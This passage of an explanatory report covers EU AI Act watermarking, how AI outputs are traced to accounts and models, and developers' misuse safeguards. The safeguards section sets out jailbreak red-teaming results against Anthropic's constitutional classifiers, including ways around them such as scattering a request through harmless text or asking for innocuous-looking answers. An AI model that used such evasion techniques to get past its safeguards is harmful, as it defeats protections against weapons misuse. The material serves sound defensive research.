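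The smaller providers are a greater concern. The audit covered 30 products that were built on another company's API or sold under their own brand without naming a model. Only two of them, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Mistral's Le Chat, appear to come from signatories. The code has therefore attracted few of the firms that were least likely to mark their output. The law still applies to firms that haven't signed, but they have to show in another way that they comply.

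### What the largest developers mark now

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Google was the only one of five leading Western developers with a text watermark in use. It found none at Anthropic, Meta or xAI, while OpenAI had developed one but was withholding it. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI both watermark text and cite the AI Act as the reason, which is the clearest sign that the law has changed what companies do.

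The table shows what each company marks as of December 2026, or at the latest date for which there is evidence.

| Company | Text | Images, audio and video | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Watermark in ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; optional for API customers worldwide | Content Credentials and watermark on images; watermark on supported audio | Company statements, 2026 |
| Google | Watermark in Gemini | Watermark on images, audio and video | Company statements and press reports, 2026 |
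| Anthropic | Watermark worldwide | Content Credentials on supported files worldwide; Claude generates no audio or video | Company statements, 2026, and one outside test of text |
| Meta | None found in late 2025 | Content Credentials and watermark on images from its consumer products | Company statements and press reports, 2024 to 2026 |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Content Credentials on images from Bing Image Creator | Audit, 2025 |
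| Mistral | Unclear | Content Credentials on images from Le Chat | Audit, 2025 |
| xAI | None found in late 2025 | Ordinary metadata on images | Audit, 2025 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | Label compulsory in China | Label compulsory in China | Legal duty, not a test |

OpenAI watermarks eligible ChatGPT and Codex text output in the EU, and API customers anywhere can choose to turn the watermark on (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). A user in the United States who asks ChatGPT for a news item about a flooded bridge therefore gets unmarked text, which a European reader may see the same day.

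Because the watermark is optional in OpenAI's API, text can also go unmarked inside the EU. If a European firm builds a writing tool on the API and doesn't switch the watermark on, its customers get unmarked text unless the firm adds its own mark. The firm is probably the provider under the AI Act and responsible for the omission. OpenAI does watermark images at the source, including for API customers, as Rijsbosch and colleagues recommended.

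Anthropic has gone further in marking text. According to the company, its watermark is also applied to text that customers generate with Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It adds Content Credentials only where Claude can create files, which excludes some of those cloud services. United Nations University points out that Anthropic has less to mark than Google, whose Gemini also generates audio and video.

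Google's SynthID covers the widest range of content, and Google began using it on Gemini's text well before the European deadline. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that Meta puts Content Credentials and invisible watermarks on images from its consumer products. In earlier years Meta also put a visible "Imagined with AI" label on the photorealistic ones.

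For Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, the most specific evidence is still the 2025 audit, which covered only images. Microsoft and Mistral have since signed the code, promising to mark all the kinds of content it covers, but xAI has made no such promise. The Future of Life Institute found no marks at xAI, while the audit found metadata in xAI's images. The audit is more reliable on this point because the auditors examined the files, whereas the institute seems to have relied mainly on what companies publish.

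Chinese developers must label their output by law, but the labels may not appear on what people outside China see. The audit included six apps from providers registered in China, and none had a machine-readable mark or a visible label. The tests took place before the Chinese rules took effect, so the result may have changed.

### Whether marks reach the viewer

The Maastricht researchers tested pictures as they came from the generator. Social networks often discard metadata, and 11 of the 19 systems that marked their pictures used metadata without an invisible watermark. If a network removed all metadata, pictures from only eight of the 50 systems could still carry a mark. Five of those eight watermarked only some of their pictures.

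Content Credentials improve this a little. Four of the five systems that used them also supported a fingerprint, which C2PA's checking tool can use to look up a picture's origin. But a viewer would have to save the picture and run the check.

Unlike China's measures, the AI Act's marking duty doesn't require social networks to display the marks they find. Meta, which both generates pictures and distributes them, has had a policy of labelling AI content on its networks since February 2024. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch), the company's European policy chief warned that a growing variety of labels could overwhelm people. The concern is reasonable, but the post doesn't include a figure for how much AI content Meta's networks label, so readers can't judge from it whether viewers see too many labels or too few.

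### Checks and enforcement since August

No fine or formal case over missing marks was publicly known by early December 2026. This is not surprising, because systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, and until then authorities could act only over newer ones.

Member states were also slow to organise. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the European Commission which authority would serve as their contact point, 高 reported, although the deadline had passed the previous August. Poland's AI office began work on 28 October and was the first national enforcement body of its kind to be fully set up, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). The office can inspect companies, fine them, and order them to correct faults or stop using a system.

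The EU has not finished its technical standards for marking or its detailed rules on making detectors work together, so in some situations companies do not know which standard they have to meet. A provider accused of inadequate marking could therefore dispute what the law requires, but it would be easier to build a case against a provider that adds no mark at all.

The European Commission's powers began on 2 August, as its *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirmed. The Commission's AI Office can demand access to the systems it supervises, inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company cooperates. Before finding a violation, the office must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can then offer commitments. If the office accepts them, it can make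 them binding and close the case without a fine.

Under the European Union's amended rules, the AI Office must publish its decisions, including the names of the companies and any penalties. An investigation could still run for months without anyone outside knowing.

Outsiders could do some of the checking. Rijsbosch and colleagues released the software they used to inspect pictures, so other researchers could repeat the audit now that both European deadlines have passed. Anyone can also file a complaint with the AI Office about a company under its direct supervision. Text is harder to audit because developers restrict access to their detectors, and Desyatirikov's attempt to test Claude without a detector gave mixed results.

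The AI Office can impose a penalty up to five years after a violation or, if the violation is continuing, up to five years after it ends. A provider the Office supervises that still exports unmarked pictures in December 2026 could therefore be fined for them in late 2031.

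## Records that link an output to an account, a model and its training data

The watermark in Claude's text can show that Claude probably helped write a passage, but not who asked for it. The signed record that Anthropic attaches to files contains no identifying information either. To find the customer behind an output, an investigator needs the account details, payment data, and logs of requests and outputs that the companies keep.

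### From a picture to a person

Suppose the picture of the flooded bridge leads a fire service to close a main road, and the police want to know who made it. All they have is a screenshot. A successful investigation might go like this:

1. A detector finds the image developer's watermark, so the police know which company to ask.
2. The developer searches its logs for the picture. A stored hash would match only the original file, so for a screenshot the developer has to compare fingerprints of the pictures' appearance.
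3. The matching entry shows a time and an API key, the secret code that a customer's software sends with each request. The key belongs to the firm that makes the photo app.
4. The firm looks up the same moment in its own log and finds the account of the user who typed the request.
5. The account leads to an email address, a payment card and an internet address, which the police can take to a bank or an internet provider.

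Fingerprints can also match the wrong picture. If the log holds 300 million pictures from the past 30 days, and two unrelated pictures have a one-in-ten-million chance of matching, a search of the whole log will return about 30 wrong matches. If the police know which day the user made the picture, the search covers about ten million pictures and returns about one wrong match. A person can then compare the candidates by eye.

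Tracing fails most easily between the developer and the user. A reseller buys access in bulk and sells it to people unknown to the developer, whose log shows one account for hundreds of users. Inside a company, twenty employees may share a key. If a programmer accidentally publishes a key, a stranger can use it to send requests in the company's name. In each case the log identifies the account but not the person. Even when the log does identify the person who requested the picture, someone else may have posted it with the false claim that the bridge was flooded.

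### How long the evidence lasts

Most of these records expire quickly. The table compares the retention periods OpenAI gives for its API with those in three Anthropic policies: *How long do you store my data?*, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

| Service | How long the company keeps prompts and outputs | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
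| OpenAI API, default | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it, or to protect OpenAI's services or other people from harm |
| OpenAI API, zero retention | Not kept | Images that may show child sexual abuse |
| Anthropic API, default | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if automated systems flag a violation |
| Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
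| Anthropic's most capable models, for customers who otherwise have zero retention | 30 days under the policy of June 2026 | Longer if flagged or if the law requires it |

When Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a chat, the company also keeps their scores for up to seven years. An investigator in 2033 could therefore learn that a 2026 chat had been flagged, long after the chat was deleted.

The longer retention periods apply only if a classifier flags the request at the time. A request for a picture of a flooded bridge looks harmless, so it would not be flagged, and the developer would by default delete the log within about a month. If the police took six weeks to reach the developer, the log would already be gone. The retention rules suit an investigation into weapons or hacking much better than one into deception, because the harm in a deception comes from what somebody later says about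 the output.

Under a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI doesn't keep requests even for those 30 days. It offers these agreements to approved customers, including for several of its image models, and makes the customers responsible for their own users' compliance with its policies. If the photo app's maker has one, OpenAI still has the firm's account and billing details, but only the firm's own log could contain the request.

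### When the customer holds the records

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to limit zero retention by requiring 30 days of storage for its "Mythos-class" models on every cloud platform that offers them. It did so because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic said that its staff could not read the stored conversations by default and that a tamper-proof log would record every exception.

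Some business customers objected to the storage rule, and Anthropic changed it within months. According to The Stack, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they can now keep it in their own cloud accounts and choose how long to retain it. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that the system had entered public beta.

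OpenAI had announced a similar arrangement in August. According to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected violation. The customer receives the full alert and may choose to share the content.

This works well when the customer is a hospital and the suspect is one of its employees, because the hospital has good reason to help. But if the customer is the suspect, the police have to obtain the records from the person they are investigating, because OpenAI has no text to give them. OpenAI can still suspend the account. For severe risks, it also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer and have staff read flagged content, but it must notify the customer in writing beforehand, which would warn a malicious customer.

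### Identity checks and police requests

Most users can open an account without showing identification, which limits what the account reveals about them. In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations in return for access to its more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may now have to provide official documents and a tax or registration number, while an individual provides a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. An individual can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to replace a suspended account. Those who fail verification keep the access they already have.

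Anthropic started asking some consumer users for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Persona, an outside company, holds the images. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic can view the records when needed, for instance to review an appeal, but does not copy them.

Yoti, the company that runs Anthropic's age check, deletes the documents and sends Anthropic only a pass or a fail, so the check adds nothing an investigator could use. It also shows that a company can confirm one fact about a user without learning who the user is.

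Anthropic shares verification data with anyone other than its fraud-prevention partners only when valid legal process requires it. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets different conditions for disclosing different records, although lawyers can dispute how well it fits conversations with a chatbot. A subpoena is enough for basic subscriber details such as a name, an address and a means of payment, but the police generally need a search warrant for the content of messages. A provider may also disclose records voluntarily in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Police can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and can renew the request once.

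Such a request cannot recover data the company has deleted or never stored. Providers generally wait for the police to ask, but US law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material themselves. This is why OpenAI keeps suspect images for human review even under zero retention.

### Which model, and which data

Finding the account does not identify the model that produced an output, because developers replace models often and the name a product displays may cover several versions. OpenAI's API therefore offers dated versions, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", which a customer can record with each request. A useful log also includes the instructions the app added to the user's prompt, the model's settings and the version of any safety filter. If a developer later discovers that one version of a filter failed for a week, it can use these records to find the affected outputs.

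A file's metadata may also name the model version, but the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* makes this optional. For plain text, the version has to come from a log.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Their providers must keep technical documentation for regulators and give firms that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Most open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they pose systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides a standard documentation form, and its signatories keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after a model goes on sale.

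All providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, must also publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary covers the main public datasets, the kinds of private and user data, and the amount of data in broad size bands. For text, the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. Providers must list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

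A photographer could learn from such a summary that a developer had scraped a particular picture site, but not whether the developer had used a specific photograph. Linking a single output to its training data requires access to the data itself. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its OLMo language models, released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in that data. A match shows where the model could have learned a phrase but doesn't prove that it learned the phrase there.

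Firms that build on several models face the simpler problem of knowing what their product contains. Software companies already keep a "bill of materials", a machine-readable list of every component in a program. Standards such as CycloneDX and SPDX extend the list to AI models and datasets, with fields for versions, licences and the model from which another was made. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that an AI system can inherit misuse risks from the model it is built on. With a bill of materials, the photo app's maker can find out in minutes whether a newly reported flaw affects its product. But the list contains only what suppliers declare, and a supplier that has copied a model has a reason not to declare it.

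### Tests for copied and distilled models

A developer may suspect that someone has fine-tuned its model (trained it further on new data) and released the result under another name. If both sets of weights are available, comparing them is the most reliable test. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether two models' weights were more alike than separate training could explain. Among 210 pairs of open models, they correctly identified every pair with a common origin.

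A developer can also prepare for such a dispute before release by training the model to give an odd, secret answer to an odd, secret prompt. Xu, Wang and colleagues tried this on 11 models in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) and found that the planted answer could survive further training. To check a suspect model, the developer only needs to be able to send it prompts. The method doesn't work for models released without a planted answer, and once the developer reveals the prompt in a dispute, whoever copied the model can block it.

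If neither option is available, the developer can compare ordinary answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave two models the same prompts and counted how often they chose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the researchers used them as a baseline. Suppose a suspect model agrees with the original on 70% of 1,000 prompts, while the most similar unrelated model agrees on 55%. Chance would typically move the second figure by about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points would be strong evidence that the suspect was derived from the original.

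Across more than 600 models, their test identified 80% to 90% of the derived ones. Of the models it flagged as derived, 90% to 95% were, so up to one positive result in ten was wrong. As with watermark detectors, that share would rise if a developer tested many models and few were copies. The models were also small, with at most four billion parameters. A positive result would justify asking a company for its training records, but it would be weak grounds for a public accusation.

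Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers, is harder to prove because the two models need not share any weights. A watermark in the answers can help, because the new model may learn some of its pattern. With access to the suspect model's weights, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected training on watermarked answers even when only 5% of the training text carried the mark (*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, 2024). An unrelated model would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 tests.

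The trace does not show how the text got into the training data. Watermarked text from Claude and Gemini is now widespread on the web, so a company that scrapes web pages may train on it without ever querying either model. Likewise, a model may call itself Claude because its scraped training data included many transcripts in which Claude does so.

Account records can fill this gap. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It based the accusation largely on internet addresses, request data and other signs of shared infrastructure, not on tests of the finished models. Such evidence can distinguish deliberate collection from accidental scraping, but outsiders cannot check it without access to Anthropic's logs.

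### Privacy and anonymous speech

The records that help to find a forger also describe people who have done nothing wrong. Prompts are especially revealing. A journalist who asks a chatbot to summarise a leaked memo gives the company the memo, and perhaps enough detail to identify the source, even if the summary doesn't mention the memo or the source.

Companies cannot guarantee that their logs will be used only to investigate misuse. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times. The users had no part in the dispute, and OpenAI had to keep saving new chats until September. Data that was never stored cannot be preserved under a court order or stolen.

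The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* addresses this concern by requiring a provider's optional logs to respect media freedom and the protection of journalists' sources. Its drafters added that the measure should not be read as "creating a general commitment to log, monitor, or retain prompts". They suggested direct logging for text and fingerprints for pictures and sound.

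Giving users control over these logs makes sense when the purpose is to check whether an AI system made something. But a malicious user can have the evidence deleted, which makes the logs nearly useless against that user. A provider that wants to investigate misuse needs a separate log with its own legal basis and stricter limits on who can read it.

Storing hashes instead of readable text reduces the exposure, though less than it seems to. A thief can't recover a long essay from its hash, but can hash a list of likely short answers and look for matches. With hashes, the provider can also detect only exact copies unless it hashes many short overlapping passages, which are easier to guess.

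Universal identity checks would do more harm than good. They would end anonymous use for dissidents, abuse victims and people with embarrassing medical questions, while a determined offender could borrow an ID, buy access from a reseller or download a model that keeps no log. Checks are much easier to justify for the few customers who want abilities that could do serious damage, such as advanced help with hacking or biology. For everyone else, keeping logs for a month, storing flagged requests for longer and issuing preservation orders quickly would give investigators a fair chance of tracing the user in serious cases. The maker of the flooded bridge picture would probably not be traced if nobody complained for six weeks. Preventing that would mean keeping everyone's harmless requests for longer, because the request for the picture looked harmless when it arrived.

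## Safeguards that prevent harmful help

Logs help investigators only after a model has given harmful help. To prevent that help, developers also use safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that make misuse harder. Safeguards work best when a request is dangerous in itself, such as a request for help producing a nerve agent. They would not have stopped the request for the flooded bridge, which looked harmless.

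### Matching safeguards to the attacker

The fifth objective of NIST AI 800-1 is to reduce misuse risk before release, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute divided it into three practices. The developer adds safeguards in proportion to the risk, estimates the "residual risk" that remains, and decides whether to release the model as planned, restrict the release or delay it. Before relying on a safeguard, the developer should have evidence that it works, for example from a red team or similar models already in use.

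Appendix B of the guidelines lists six kinds of measure. A developer can improve the model's training, detect and block attempted misuse, limit access to its abilities, release the model in stages, work with other organisations on protections outside the model, or stop developing it. The institute offered these as examples and warned that their effectiveness varies widely.

The right safeguards depend on who might attack. For chemical and biological weapons, the institute described three kinds of attacker besides states: a lone person or small group with little expertise, an individual with advanced scientific training, and an organised violent group with some money and perhaps access to a laboratory. Basic API restrictions and user checks can keep out unskilled attackers, but they do much less against an expert who can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

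Attackers also differ in how many answers they need. A novice needs detailed, correct answers to nearly every question along the way, and cannot tell when one is wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. This is a sensible test for novices, but an expert may need help with only one or two steps, so a safeguard that passes the test could still fail against an expert.

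### Filtering the training data

The earliest safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The institute's examples include biological sequence data and known sexual images of children. A model trained without this material can provide less of it, however cleverly the user asks. Filtering the training data also requires no extra computation each time the model answers.

The institute listed several limits to leaving some biology data out of training. A model may generalise from related material to what the developer left out, and someone who steals the weights can train the model on the missing data. Leaving the data out also hinders researchers who want the knowledge for good purposes.

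Generalisation is probably becoming a bigger problem. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this task, but its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models. The result suggests that removing a narrow set of documents from the training data may not remove the skill, although the test did not examine data filtering.

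### Training the model to refuse

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. This works against people who ask directly and again adds no cost per answer, but it is weak against anyone who persists.

To test refusal training, Sharma and colleagues assembled thousands of jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. They discarded any that failed even on a model without safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with refusal training as its only protection, blocked 14% of the rest.

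Refusal training also only slightly lowered the success rate of a sample of prompts written by human testers, from about 16% to 14%. The rate was low without it because the testers were trying to get past a filter and often changed the question so much that even an unprotected model gave no harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may refuse more reliably.

### Filters on prompts and outputs

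Developers therefore add classifiers, separate models that sort prompts or outputs into allowed and disallowed. Anthropic built its first "constitutional classifiers" in five steps:

1. Staff wrote a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A model without safety training wrote questions and answers on both sides of the line.
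3. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and combined them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise disguised requests.
4. Engineers trained one classifier on prompts and another on outputs, adding harmless text to limit false alarms.
5. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms below a fixed limit.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate crosses the threshold. Training minimises

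*L* = λ*L*ₜₑₓₜ + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ).

Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from *y*. *L*ₜₑₓₜ is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. The software can't reverse a decision to stop, so during training the engineers gradually replace each estimate with the highest estimate up to that token.

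### The first large test

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited actively took part. They had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the prototype, to answer ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on this, with a likely range of 3,242 to 7,417.

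None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When only answers as detailed as the unguarded model's counted, no report contained more than five, and the most successful tester got six across all their reports.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. The testers' successes are also hard to interpret. Many testers exploited the grading by rewording a question until it was almost innocent or by producing very long answers that mentioned the right terms, which made the filter look weaker than it was. But Anthropic paid for answers with half the detail, so testers had little reason to look for stronger attacks. One apparent universal jailbreak was due to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

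Anthropic then trained a second version, using smaller classifiers and covering only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of 5,681 jailbreak attempts, of kinds absent from the training data, from 86% to under 5%. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. When the researchers applied the same methods to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, so the second version's small increase in refusals depends partly on its narrow coverage.

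### Two stages instead of one

Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute. A design that needs less uses a small classifier to screen every exchange and a better one to check whatever the small one flags. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because a flag leads only to a second check, not a refusal.

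Suppose that 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful. Stage one flags 5% of all exchanges and catches 98% of the harmful ones. Stage two catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly blocks 1% of the others.

| | Harmful exchanges | Innocent exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by stage one | 98 | 499,902 |
| Blocked by stage two | about 93 | about 5,000 |
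| Answered in the end | about 7 | about 9,994,900 |

If stage two checked all the traffic by itself, it would stop 95 harmful exchanges but block about 100,000 innocent ones. Adding stage one lets two more harmful exchanges through and spares about 95,000 innocent ones. The real benefit is probably smaller, because stage one flags the exchanges closest to the line between harmful and innocent, where stage two is most likely to make mistakes.

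Even with two stages, about 98% of the blocked exchanges are harmless. As with watermark detectors, this is because harmful cases are so rare. A single block is therefore poor grounds for suspending an account.

The average computing cost per exchange is

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *e* is the share of exchanges that stage one passes on. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a first stage that cost a third as much as the second and passed on about 10%. With *c*₂ set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the screening stage accounts for about 77% of it.

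The Anthropic researchers therefore replaced that stage with a probe, which reuses numbers that the guarded model computes anyway as it writes. If *a*ₜ is the list of those numbers at token *t*, the probe's estimate is

*p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *a*ₜ + *b*),

where training sets *w* and *b*, and σ converts the result into a probability. In the researchers' example, this takes about 20,000 times less calculation per token than a small separate classifier. The probe passed on 5.5% of exchanges, so *C* falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous cost.

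One odd token could set off a probe, so the software averages the probe's scores over recent tokens. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining a probe with a classifier works better than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because a probe and a classifier tend to make different mistakes.

### Testing the cheaper filters

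Anthropic's first classifiers examined prompts and outputs separately, and further testing found two general ways around them. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking material, or have the model answer in terms that seemed innocent without the prompt. The newer classifiers evaluate the output together with the prompt.

Disguises of this kind also make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. The researchers were worried by the gap between the two lower scores, because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

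Testers attacked four designs in turn. In the table, a bypass is serious if it worked on more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| Design | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
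| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the design with the probe, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. They found one serious bypass, which took 30 hours to find. In December 2025, Anthropic ran this design on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything, to see how much of that traffic it would have refused.

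The reduction in computation is large and convincing. The evidence for better protection is weaker because testers found so few serious bypasses. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about 3.7 serious bypasses on average, and there would be one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers, although they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

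Cunningham and colleagues compared their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 study. But they measured a rate of 0.073% for the older design themselves, so a fairer estimate is that the refusal rate fell by about a third.

OpenAI also filters in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks only whether content is about biology, and one that uses more compute then examines what the first flags. Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreak attempts instead. A topic is probably easier to recognise than an intention, but filtering by topic also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

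### Biology and cyber filters in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for the general public, has classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When a classifier fires, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

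Fable 5's biology filter was far broader than earlier filters, which had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) attributes the change to a new concern that sophisticated attackers, including state weapons programmes, could pass off dangerous work as normal research. Anthropic could not yet reliably tell the two apart, so it launched Fable with almost all biology blocked.

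Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on the cyber safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. In a separate test by one of Anthropic's partners, Fable complied with none of the harmful single-message requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

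On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government issued an export control directive. A jailbreak technique had prompted the controls, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The models returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. An attacker who can keep trying could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63%.

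Anthropic has since narrowed both filters. In August it rewrote the constitution for biology with expert advice and retrained the classifier. These changes reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable can now interpret lab results and help with coursework, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

In September, users of the coding tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of this drop came from a change in the rules, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do, but it may not write code to exploit them.

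Two outside organisations tested the new cyber safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, so its filter still triggers more often than the one on Claude Opus 5.

One benchmark gives a rough idea of how much the filters reduce the model's usefulness to ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Both use the same underlying model, so most of the difference is probably due to the safeguards.

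### Limits on tools and volume

A developer can also withhold the features that make a model most useful to an attacker. In pilot studies by the American and British AI safety institutes, models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run code and use biology software. Offering such tools only to known customers would therefore limit what anonymous users could do.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute also advised developers to consider when to allow customers to fine-tune a model through the API, because a customer could train it on dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often.

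Volume limits slow the search for a jailbreak. Testers needed 198,000 attempts to find one serious bypass of Anthropic's probe design. Someone with one account and a limit of 200 requests a day would need more than two and a half years to send that many. With 100 accounts it would take ten days, so a volume limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain. The limit also hinders legitimate heavy users, such as a security firm that scans thousands of files for a client.

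To hinder distillation, Anthropic limited a feature in September. New API accounts can no longer edit Claude's earlier turns in a conversation while keeping the transcript of its reasoning, a combination that distillers had used to extract that reasoning. The company expects the change to affect the custom software of a small number of customers.

### Access for vetted researchers

Access tiers let a developer block a subject for the public without blocking it for everyone. The institute suggested three levels of access for chemistry and biology. Model abilities with many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse may require only a basic identity check and monitoring. Abilities that could enable serious harm, especially with transmissible agents, may also require proof that the user works for a suitable institution. Abilities with almost no legitimate use may require highly restricted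 access and continuous monitoring.

Anthropic has two such programmes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Each relaxes only the safeguards relevant to the person's work, so the cyber filter still applies to a vetted biologist who asks for help with hacking. This limits the damage if the wrong person gains access to an account.

The programmes opened slowly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. In September Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and the first life scientists had just enrolled. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced discounted plans for academic laboratories but noted that biologists and chemists would still be limited to its Opus-class models. By 9 November Anthropic had recently expanded both programmes,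 and organisations could apply for Mythos through either one, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Vetting confirms who someone is and where they work, but not what they intend to do. It also favours people at established institutions. An independent security researcher or a scientist at a small foreign university may have an equally good reason for access but find it much harder to prove.

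### The complaint from researchers

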